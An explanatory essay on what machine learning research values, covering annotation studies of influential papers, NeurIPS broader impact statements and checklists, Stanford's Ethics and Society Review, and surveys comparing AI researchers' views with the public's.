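Machine learning researchers publish thousands of papers a year, and in each one they have to persuade reviewers that their result is worth having. Starting in 2020, several teams studied these papers to find out what the field rewards, which may differ from what researchers endorse in open letters or lists of principles.

### What makes one model better than another

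In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, presented at a conference in January 2020, Dotan and Milli (2019) argued that social values enter the field when researchers decide how to compare different types of model, long before anyone builds a product.

Suppose model A diagnoses 80% of cases correctly after training on 1,000 scans and 85% after training on a million, while model B diagnoses 60% and 95% correctly. B is better for a company with a million scans, but A is better for a small hospital with 1,000. A contest that trains both models on a million scans would rank B first for everyone, including the hospital.

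Dotan and Milli think something like this happened with deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Their example is ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images whose creators ran an annual contest to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. In 2012 the only deep learning entry won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

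Dotan and Milli attribute the field's turn to deep learning after the 2012 ImageNet contest partly to ImageNet's size. Its 2010 contest used about 1.46 million images, compared with 19,737 in an older and better-established contest. The usual explanation is that deep learning had proved itself, but a Swiss team had won four computer vision contests with it in the previous year and a half without the same effect. After 2012, researchers increasingly judged models by how well they did with huge datasets and a lot of computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best. The computing power used for leading results had been doubling every two years and began to double about every three and a half months.

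These conditions favour some social values over others. Expensive chips give rich companies an advantage, large datasets often contain personal information, and long training runs use a lot of energy. Dotan and Milli argue that cheaper chips would not fully solve the first problem, because researchers would still depend on the companies that make the chips.

The argument shows that researchers made a choice, but not that they chose badly. In 2019 Dotan and Milli could point out that deep learning did less well at logical reasoning. Deep learning has since become very good at mathematics, so the researchers who expected its success with images to carry over were largely right. That success doesn't address objections to the loss of privacy or the dependence on a few companies.

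### How six people annotated 100 papers

Dotan and Milli relied on the history of one technique. Birhane and five colleagues, including Dotan, instead looked for values in the wording of 100 of the most cited papers published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

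The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work. They read ten randomly chosen papers sentence by sentence, looking for these and adding any other value they noticed, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. They then did the same for the whole set of papers, adding more values by consensus. They ultimately checked every sentence for 75 values, merged the ones that overlapped, such as accuracy and performance, and reported 59.

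*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, a 2019 paper by Rowan Zellers and others, describes a program built to write fake news articles so that researchers could study how to detect them. Birhane and colleagues quote several sentences from the paper in their appendix, starting with the first sentence of the abstract.

| Sentence (shortened) | Values the annotators recorded |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in generating language "has raised dual-use concerns" | Progress |
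| The best models for generating disinformation are also the best at detecting it | Applies to real world |
| Video platforms already use neural networks to filter uploads | Applies to real world |
| An adversary might also generate comments, or change a few sentences in a human-written article | Learning from humans |

The first sentence warns that people could misuse the technology, but its only label is "progress". Labels cover what a sentence presents as desirable, so the team recorded warnings separately, by grading how fully each paper discussed possible negative effects. The last sentence's label is hard to explain because the sentence is about attackers, and another annotator might well have chosen a different label.

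In the same appendix, the team also gave the label "beneficence" to a sentence about a mathematical technique that "has several benefits" and to one about a training method's "beneficial effect" on test results. Neither sentence mentions any benefit to people, so counting these labels overstates how often researchers try to do good.

The team also graded each paper's "justificatory chain", the reasoning that leads from a broad goal to the particular project. To get the top grade, authors had to argue for the social need in as much detail as they would normally give a technical point. The invented examples below are for a paper on the diagnostic tool from the first section.

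| Grade | What the paper on the tool might say | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention a societal need | The tool beats earlier systems on a standard test | 68% |
| States a need without justifying the connection | Patients need better diagnosis | 17% |
| Somewhat justifies the connection | The tool finds illnesses that doctors often miss | 11% |
| Rigorously justifies the connection | Explains how many patients these errors harm, and why the tool would prevent that harm in a working clinic | 4% |

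These shares are approximate. In the appendix, which lists each paper's grade, three papers got the top grade and nine got the next one down, instead of four and eleven.

### What the papers praised and left out

Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) followed at 89%, then building on past work at 88%, quantitative evidence at 85%, efficiency at 84% and novelty at 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team looked for such principles from the start.

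Ninety-eight of the 100 papers mentioned no possible negative effects, including papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. Of the other two, one mentioned negative effects briefly, and the fake news paper discussed them.

The 68% of papers that mention no societal need may still be useful to society. A proof about why neural networks learn, for example, could help many people even if the paper never mentions them. The figure reflects what authors thought they had to write. Conference papers have strict length limits, and Birhane and colleagues argue that these force authors to choose what to emphasise for reviewers. If so, most authors expected reviewers to care about accuracy and not to mind if the paper left out who would benefit.

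### How much the count can support

Birhane and colleagues chose the most cited papers rather than a random sample because they think these papers both reflect the field's values and set an example for other authors. The percentages therefore don't describe machine learning papers in general. The researchers say they aimed to understand these papers in depth, and they leave the question of how far the results generalise to later work.

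As a rough check, Birhane and colleagues used their own labels to train simple programs to recognise values, then ran them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values came out in broadly the same order, but the programs recognised most of them poorly, and the team advised readers to be highly sceptical of the result.

Another problem is that annotators often disagreed. Two people read 40% of the papers independently, and their labels matched 87% of the time. Most values are absent from most texts, so two annotators will often agree just by leaving a label out. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.45, which the team calls moderate. If the 87% and the 0.45 describe the same judgements, chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement.

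The team replies that other researchers might label particular sentences differently but would probably find the same leading values. The annotators' rankings of the values did agree well, and the reply is convincing for performance, which appeared in nearly every paper. It is less convincing for rare values, where a few doubtful labels can change the result. The annotators agreed more closely on the grades, with a kappa of 0.60 for societal justification and 0.79 for negative effects, so the 68% and 98% figures are more reliable than the counts of less common values.

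### From accuracy to power

Birhane and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that researchers define their leading values in ways that centralise power. They mean that these definitions mostly benefit people who are already powerful and neglect the least advantaged.

They point out that the papers measure performance by averaging correctness over all predictions, weighted equally. A high score can then hide losses for a small group, as the average did for rural patients in the first section's health service example. High performance also usually requires large datasets, which rich organisations can collect and process most easily.

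Efficiency could let people with little equipment do more. But Birhane and colleagues found that only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources. Many papers presented evidence that efficiency makes bigger systems possible, but none presented evidence that it helps poorer communities or reduces emissions.

This is good evidence that authors rarely considered who gains from their work, but weaker evidence that power became more concentrated as a result, because the team collected no data on who used the methods. A cheaper method can help a small laboratory even if its inventors write only about scale. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes both effects. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can adapt an open one on a moderate budget, so scaling up spreads good open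 models and also entrenches the large firms. A hospital could gain a useful tool by adapting an open model and still depend on the firm that trained it.

The team's figures on companies support part of the claim.

| Share of the papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author at a "big tech" company | 13% | 47% |
| Any corporate tie, through an author or funding | 45% | 79% |
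| Any tie to a "big tech" company | 21% | 66% |

The 79% includes papers that had company funding but no author who worked at a company, which made up 24% of the 2018/19 papers. Universities still had ties to 81% of the papers.

Companies were more prominent among influential papers than at the conferences as a whole. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found that 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019 had authors from companies.

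These findings do not show that companies changed what the field values, because the team did not compare papers with and without corporate ties, and left comparisons between years to future research. Companies may have pushed researchers towards performance and scale, or hired people who already cared about both. The team describes the corporate presence as "consistent with" values that centralise power, and attributes the causal arguments to other authors. In its conclusion, the team is less careful and says that the field promotes the concentration of power. Since the team published all its annotations, others could at least test whether papers with corporate ties express different values.

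### A value that can hide a use

Some researchers study how to attack machine learning systems and how to defend against such attacks. An attack might make small changes to a photograph so that a program misidentifies it. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, argue that such attacks could be socially useful. For example, a person could alter photographs before posting them online so that a face recognition company cannot identify the people in them. Most work on such tools comes from outside the core of this research community, and Albert and colleagues asked why.

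Researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 and kept 91 on attacks and defences. Of these, 88 had a broader impact statement, a passage about the work's possible effects on society. In 62 statements, the authors treated robustness, meaning resistance to attack, as good in itself. In 11 they did not, often because they thought its value depended on how people use the system, and the other 15 were unclear. In 38 statements, the authors assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good. In eight they rejected this assumption, and in 42 they took no clear position.

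If police use face recognition to find peaceful protesters, a more robust system makes the protesters easier to find. A researcher who assumes that robustness is always good will not think of building a tool to defeat such a system.

Albert and colleagues showed that the assumption is common but did not test whether it stops researchers from building such tools. Funding could matter too, since the military supported 32 of the 91 papers and companies 28. Caution is also reasonable, because a method that hides a protester could help a fraudster fool an identity check.

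### Counting values in 226,600 abstracts

A whole field is too large for six people to read closely, so Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) trained programs to detect research values in paper abstracts. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, they collected 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022 in 86 conferences and journals, covering 32 areas of computer science.

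After reading 100 abstracts, the researchers settled on ten values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, integrity (which includes fairness and privacy), society, and usability. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,032 sentences for these values, taking one sentence from each of 12 abstracts per conference or journal, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

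The programs look for words and phrases associated with each value. On about 310 sentences set aside for testing, they had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the relevant sentences and rarely flags others. With so few test sentences, the scores for uncommon values may depend on very few examples. Most of the programs that Birhane and colleagues tried had scored 0.5 or less, but those programs had to recognise many more values and were tested on different sentences. Large language models given a few examples did worse than the word-list programs on at least five of the ten values.

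The emphasis on performance and novelty varies across computer science. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which is close to what Birhane and colleagues found. Researchers in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing wrote more about openness and less about efficiency and novelty than those in traditional areas.

Jiang and colleagues also report that seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts between 2013 and 2022. They do not name the seven, so it is unclear whether society and integrity are among them. They conclude that AI researchers now state their values more clearly. Longer abstracts could also explain the increase, since they have more room to mention values, and Jiang and colleagues report no adjustment for length.

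*Research Borderlands* (2025), which reuses the ten values to compare research communities, defines "society" as the potential of research to bring about social change, promote well-being and address the challenges that communities face. An author can meet this definition with one hopeful sentence, so even a proven rise in the "society" value would need careful interpretation.

### Whether papers have changed since 2019

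The newest papers that Birhane and colleagues read came out before ChatGPT and before NeurIPS first required impact statements. Nobody appears to have repeated their sentence-by-sentence annotation on papers from 2023 or later, so it is unknown whether the share of influential papers that mention no societal need is still 68%.

The closest substitute is a study by Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*. They trained a program on 1,000 labelled sentences to recognise ethical values and social concerns, then applied it to 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024. About 12% of the papers had a main research question about such a concern. The proportion of societal content fluctuated without a clear trend.

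They also report that 26% of all the sentences they examined were societal. This is hard to reconcile with their averages for different types of team, none of which exceeds 20.9%, so the 12% is probably a better guide. Even 12% may be too high for technical AI research, because one of the four subject categories they included was "Computers and Society".

Markus and colleagues classified authors by their earlier publications and found that the people writing about society had changed. Teams of only computer scientists and engineers produced 49% of the sentences about society in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26% to 4%. Those mixed teams were still much more likely to ask a societal question, doing so in 35% of their papers compared with 8%. Computer scientists may have become more interested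 in society, but they increasingly define its problems without social scientists or humanities scholars.

Research on fairness has grown too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 53 papers on fairness and bias in 2021 and 156 in 2025, within a collection of 692. Since AI research also grew, the increase doesn't show that fairness takes up a larger share of it. Nearly half of the 692 papers proposed or studied general methods instead of a particular use such as health care.

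*Position* (2026), an essay, argues that machine learning should value ideas above small gains on leaderboards, and says the field still often judges work by benchmark numbers. This suggests that the emphasis on performance outlasted the papers of 2019, though the essay is an argument rather than a survey.

Even if more papers mentioned benefits to society, the research would not necessarily be more beneficial. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, point out that nobody holds researchers responsible if the social benefits they promise never arrive. Other papers can even cite the promise as support for their own work. One paper described face recognition as "convenient and non-intrusive", for example, but police in the United States arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a face recognition error.

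Kou and colleagues say that even papers in the applied tracks of major conferences tend to rely only on benchmark scores. They contrast these tracks with a smaller conference, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, which for over thirty years has asked for systems that are already in use and have measurable benefits. Researchers might object that they are not trained to predict social effects, and that a general method can have thousands of uses. That is a fair reason not to demand a forecast from every theorist, but a weaker excuse for researchers who promise a benefit, since they could test the promise or leave it out.

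## Conferences ask authors about social impact, from 2020

Birhane and colleagues found hardly any discussion of possible harm in the influential papers they read, the newest from 2019. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a "broader impact statement" that covered possible harms as well as benefits. The rule reached much of the field, as NeurIPS (2021) counted more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020.

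The rule followed a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists that peer reviewers consider the harm computing research can do. Some researchers called the requirement an experiment, though it had no comparison group. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that its purpose was also unclear. Anyone judging whether it had worked therefore had to choose their own test.

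### The rules in 2020

The statement did not count towards the page limit. The organisers told authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes", but authors who thought the question did not apply to their work could just say so. The organisers promised that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject one on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably wonder whether admitting a risk might lead to rejection.

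The name "broader impact" may also have misled some authors. Funding agencies such as the NSF had long asked applicants about "broader impacts", and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that the agencies' wording tends to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, suspect that some authors confused the two requirements and wrote their statements as they would for a grant application.

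NeurIPS also started an ethics review, which it later described as a pilot. Iason Gabriel, whose account of alignment appears in the first section, chaired the review. Technical reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and a separate group with expertise in ethics then examined them. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions, according to figures that Kou and colleagues cite.

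### What the authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

About 10% of authors opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which were opt-outs. They found 74 of these ambiguous, so the true share could be between 7% and 11%. Opting out was most common in theory papers, at 25%, compared with 2% in papers on applications. Three-quarters of theory authors therefore wrote something, although the organisers had made it easy to opt out.

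Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements chosen at random and sorted the consequences that authors named. They stopped at 300 because further statements rarely added new themes.

| Consequence | Share of the 300 statements | An example from the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Cheaper parcel deliveries by drone |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic scores that are more accurate for people of European ancestry |
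| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Safer self-driving cars |
| Privacy | 19% | Targeting people by their patterns of activity |
| Environment | 10% | Less energy spent on computing |
| Work | 6% | Automated calls that replace community health workers |
| Media | 6% | Manipulated images in fake news |

Machine learning researchers already praised efficiency, robustness and accuracy in their papers. Many authors listed these qualities again as impacts, often without explaining how they would change anyone's life. The meaning of "bias" was also sometimes unclear. One paper on removing noise from images warned that failures could cause "biases" in later systems, where "biases" could mean discrimination or statistical error.

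Of the statements, 64% referred to somebody the work might affect, but often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually in terms no more exact than "immediate" or "long-term". Some authors described several benefits and ended with one sentence of caution, for example that armies might use the method. Others wrote that their work had no negative effects. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how often each of these patterns occurred.

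Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance of positive and negative language by counting synonyms. The average statement had 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. They acknowledge that this method is crude. An author who writes that a tool could be used in hospitals probably means it as a benefit, but the count would miss it.

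Despite these weaknesses, the statements contain far more about harm than the papers Birhane and colleagues read. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because those papers were among the most cited, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the rule.

### Two hours at the end of a project

An impact statement does not show how much thought its authors gave it. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS in 2020. Nanayakkara et al. and Ashurst et al. both report the results. Most respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Many treated it with "nonchalance" or saw it as a burden, and they were unsure how anyone would assess it. Some supporters of the rule valued the thinking it made them do, and 16% asked others for help.

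Fifty people are too few for precise percentages, but the short statements are consistent with those findings. The rule's timing also limited its effect in the first year. The organisers announced it when many projects were well advanced, and Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the statements that most authors had written them near the end of their projects. By then, authors could describe a risk but could hardly change their data or research question.

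The GPT-3 paper shows how a team could put more effort into assessing social impact. Its list of contributions names several people who analysed fairness and possible threats, but few university groups could spare that many for this work.

### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021 a new group of organisers dropped the separate statement. They had reviewed a survey of authors, a workshop and similar efforts elsewhere, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. Authors now filled in a checklist, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The discussion could go anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, which authors could use for another experiment instead.

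The checklist combines questions about effects on society with many questions of other kinds. For instance, NeurIPS (2021) said authors should comment on whether their data identify individuals or contain bias against protected groups. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, distinguish the integrity of research, harm done during it, and its later consequences, and argue that confusing them has made disputes worse. An author can answer questions about integrity and data from the project's records, but has to guess at the later consequences.

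The 2021 NeurIPS question on social impact covered only harm. NeurIPS now asks authors whether they discuss both positive and negative effects, and those who answer "no" or "N/A" must give a reason. Papers without the checklist are rejected before review. NeurIPS confirmed in 2025 that authors don't need a section called "broader impacts". For the ethics review, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to read up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July.

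Under the guidelines, authors should consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results and from deliberate misuse, but only if there is a "direct path" from the research to the harm. Authors who build a better image generator should mention faked pictures of real people. Authors who develop a general method for training neural networks need not mention that someone could use it to build such a generator faster. Without some such limit, every paper on training methods would have to list everything people do with AI. But the limit excuses researchers who develop general methods, which can end up in far more products than any one image generator.

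Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this exemption for *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, a theory paper on why large neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. They propose a measure that tracks this ability and that researchers can calculate from the training process, without holding back test data. They answered "N/A" to the question on broader impacts and explained that the work is foundational, proposes no system for use and has no direct path to a specific effect, good or bad.

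That answer follows the rules and gives the required reason, but it doesn't mention that a measure that needs no spare data might help a hospital with few scans. This benefit is speculative, and the authors may have been right not to promise it. One paper can't show how theorists usually answer.

### The arguments over requiring it

Some critics think the requirement is too weak to matter. Reviewers could not reject a paper for a thoughtless statement alone, so authors had little to gain from writing a careful one. Some copied the organisers' phrase about having no "foreseeable societal consequence". Other critics doubt that computer scientists can predict social effects at all. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a worry that the results would be closer to "speculative fiction".

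Other researchers fear that ethics requirements are too strong. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) trace the dispute to two views of science. "Atomists" think scientists should establish facts and leave values to others, while "holists" think facts and values can't be separated. The three researchers place themselves at different points between these views and present the case for each.

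On the atomist side, they describe ethics reviewers who misunderstand the technical work. A reviewer might reject a method for explaining a language model because the model is unfair, even though the method revealed the unfairness. They also warn that fear of rejection could lead researchers to work out of sight, and that strict rules could stop a good idea early. Their example is Fruit, a chess program released openly in 2004. It played well below the best humans, but other programmers improved on its ideas until their programs were almost unbeatable.

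These fears apply more to ethics review than to the statement, which could not by itself get a paper rejected. Greene and colleagues say they have seen unwarranted rejections, including in their own experience, but they give no figures. The chess example is a mild test of the argument, because there was little reason to stop Fruit. A tool for identifying people in crowds would be a harder one.

Greene and colleagues, on the holist side, argue that writing and criticising statements trains researchers to notice consequences, and that open debate can reveal a harm before companies build it into their products. Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that the statements also helped technical reviewers decide which papers to flag, but the organisers published little about how ethics affected rejections.

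Other conferences copied the requirement, which is the best evidence for it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. Its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, so any reader can compare the answers with the research. The spread shows that asking about social effects has become normal. In Baum's terms, however, the requirement is still an extrinsic measure, and a researcher can comply for years without coming to care about the social effects of the work.

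### Stanford makes the money wait

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to answer questions about social impact before they receive funding. It was a response to a gap in existing oversight. American universities have institutional review boards to protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so an AI project that uses existing data often gets no ethics review. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about this gap gave him the idea for the review.

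*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of a review of grant proposals at Stanford's AI institute. Applicants had to submit a statement with their proposal naming risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. For each risk, they had to state a principle for reducing it and explain how that principle changed their design. The institute picked the proposals it wanted to fund and sent them to a panel of professors from fields such as medicine, history, philosophy and computer science. At least two panellists read each proposal. If they had concerns, the applicants had to respond, sometimes more than once, before the institute released any money. The panel could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

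One proposal was for AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The applicants promised to work with experts on educational equality and to test the system on diverse groups. The panel also asked whether schools would use the system to replace teachers, so the applicants agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

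The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants wrote most often about who was represented in their data, while panellists most often raised harm to particular groups. This is some evidence that authors working alone miss risks that others notice.

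People from 23 of the 35 small-grant projects answered a survey, and 58% of them felt that the process had influenced their design. Among those who had to respond to the panel, 67% felt this way. In interviews, however, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and one of these had changed the project's main question to focus on privacy. Six expected an influence later, five saw none, and one had already collected the data and could no longer make changes.

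These are self-reports, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers would have done without the review. Some people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The changes it led to could also be fairly weak. A team building a sensor for stress at work gave the panel a plan to protect data but no design to stop employers from misusing a commercial version. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, which affects the team's papers more than the sensor itself.

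Stanford HAI (2024) told the NSF that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). The letter has no newer figures on how many projects changed. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF ask every applicant about possible harm as well as benefit. But a year later the National Science Board recommended renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits", which doesn't mention harm.

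The Stanford review handles risk better than benefit. A medical researcher told the interviewers that the review had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the good outweighed the bad. In the first year, the panel included no one from the communities the projects might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

### Making authors defend their promises

Kou and colleagues call researchers' statements about what a method will do for people "social claims", and the difference between these claims and what happens in practice the "claim-reality gap". Researchers might promise better care for patients, for example, but support the promise only with a score on a standard test. Kou and colleagues describe the gap as a "dead zone of accountability", meaning a part of research whose habits and rules resist outside scrutiny.

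They answer three likely defences of the present system. One is that social effects are not a machine learning researcher's job. They reply that researchers can do something about these effects without doing everything, and that outside pressure can improve science. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS activists objected to drug trials on very uniform groups of patients, and scientists went on to develop a second valid kind of trial, closer to ordinary medical practice.

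Another defence is that authors could just delete the promises. Kou and colleagues think readers and funders would still assume a benefit, because the field rewards usefulness. They also respond to the complaint that nobody can trace a harm back to a sentence in a paper, saying that the link is unknown but could be found.

Under their proposal, authors would state each social claim openly and support it with evidence, and reviewers would examine it as they now examine a claim about accuracy. Researchers who study how people use computers would first collect claims from published papers, sort them into types and list the evidence that suits each type, such as observations of a system in use or feedback from the field. A diagram in the paper could then link each claim to its evidence.

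For the diagnostic tool in the first section, an average accuracy of 90% would no longer be enough to support a claim of "better care for patients". A reviewer could ask which patients benefit, and the authors would have to report the losses in rural areas or limit the claim to the city. Even then, accurate diagnoses would not show that anyone got better treatment.

Kou and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they leave the detailed rules to later work. Reviewers would need expertise that many of them lack, and conferences already struggle to handle thousands of papers. Many authors would probably choose the easiest option and delete their promises. That might do more good than Kou and colleagues acknowledge, because later papers and grant applications couldn't cite the unpublished promises.

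### Changes to projects and changes to wording

Only Stanford's design has evidence that it changed projects, mainly from four people's accounts and the commitments applicants made to the panel. It had two advantages over the NeurIPS statement. Researchers answered before they started their projects, and they had to satisfy the panel to get funding. The NeurIPS statement clearly changed what authors wrote, but it is unknown whether it changed what they later studied. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing authors and comparing statements across years, but the comparison became harder once authors could put the discussion anywhere in a paper.

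Stanford is better placed to find out because its panellists score their concern about each proposal from one to five and use the scores to help decide who must respond. Researchers could compare projects that narrowly passed with those that narrowly did not, and check a few years later what each team had built. None of the studies of either scheme has looked at whether the research benefited the people it was supposed to help.

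## What AI researchers say and how the public differs, from 2019

Researchers write impact statements knowing that a reviewer or funder will read them. In interviews and surveys, they answer questions directly, usually with no paper or grant at stake, and members of the public can answer the same survey questions.

### What developers say in interviews

Brown and colleagues looked for qualitative studies, mainly interviews and focus groups, of what people who build AI think about its effects. From 386 search results covering 2013 to mid-2023, they kept 27 studies. Most of these took place in rich countries, so the team searched again for studies of researchers from underrepresented regions and found only four more.

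They separated concern about a tool's quality from concern about its effect on society. For the invented diagnostic tool, a developer concerned with quality would ask whether the training scans were reliable, while one concerned with society might ask whether the health service would close rural clinics once it had the tool.

Brown and colleagues conclude that most practitioners end up focusing on the tool's legality, data quality and bias. Bingley and colleagues (2023), for example, compared 70 developers with 135 users in the United States and Australia. Both groups cared about quality, but the developers cared less than the users about social impact.

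Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners at companies, universities and public bodies in Australia. The practitioners worried more about complying with the law than about wider ethical questions or how AI might transform society. Since laws such as the EU's AI Act don't require a system to benefit anyone, a developer who aims only to comply with the law could release a diagnostic tool without asking who benefits from it.

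There is a case for this attitude, since elected legislators have a better claim than programmers to decide what society should accept. But it only works where legislators have decided, and Orr and Davis published their study four years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

Some developers may care about social effects but lack the training or authority to deal with them. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Stahl and others of 42 people working with data systems. All knew about ethics as a concept, but many felt they had no training in it beyond technical fixes for problems such as bias. Madaio and others interviewed 33 practitioners at three technology companies and found that the companies often put customers ahead of groups the system might disadvantage. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) draws on interviews with 25 industry researchers and offers a template for such researchers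 to assess the social effects of their work, which 15 research interns tried out.

Practitioners in low- and middle-income countries seemed more aware of how wealth and political power determine who benefits from AI. Heng and others interviewed 16 people in Cambodia and Senegal, who named foreign consultants and foreign governments as key actors in their countries' AI. The Senegalese participants added that private companies often held the data they needed. By contrast, the 26 practitioners Hautala and Ahlqvist interviewed in Finland and Singapore expected everyone to use AI eventually, much as people use electricity. Some also worried about inequality, but most were sceptical of regulation.

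This contrast rests on a few studies that asked different questions. Heng and others wanted to map who runs AI in each country, which would naturally bring up foreign influence. Brown and colleagues left out non-English papers and papers on a single field such as health care, and they acknowledge that practitioners in poorer countries may concentrate on such specific needs.

### Similar fears, different hopes

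*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world by a team at University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024. The survey reused some questions that the Office for National Statistics had asked the UK public in 2023.

| Opinion | AI researchers (2024) | UK public (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
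| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The 87% includes researchers who think the benefits and risks are equal, so it doesn't show that 87% expect AI to do more good than harm. Some of the gap comes from the 15% of the public and 4% of researchers who gave neither answer. Without them, the figures would be 91% for researchers and 67% for the public, a gap of 24 points instead of 30.

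The 36% is harder to interpret because it is larger than the 28% who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of the public saw no possible benefit but did not say the risks were greater. Some of them may have been unable to think of an example.

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harm. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

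*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) found a similar pattern in the United States. In spring 2022, Bao asked roughly 2,200 AI scientists to rate how likely various effects of AI were, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). A sample of 2,700 US adults had answered the same questions in early 2020.

| Possible effect of AI | AI scientists (average) | US public (average) |
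|---|---|---|
| Improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The scientists thought the benefits were much more likely than the public did, but their ratings of these four risks are within 0.2 points of the public's. The two surveys were two years apart, though both came before ChatGPT's release.

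Bao also grouped people by their combinations of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, expected both large benefits and large risks. Someone in this group and someone who expects AI to change very little might both answer "about equal" if a poll asks only whether benefits outweigh risks, though the two would probably want different policies.

The sizes of such groups depend heavily on the method. Bao's dissertation classed 21% of the scientists as sceptics who expected high risks and low benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a 2025 article by Bao and two colleagues, based on the same survey, put the figure at 9.5%. In each analysis, the scientists were more likely than the public to expect both high risks and high benefits.

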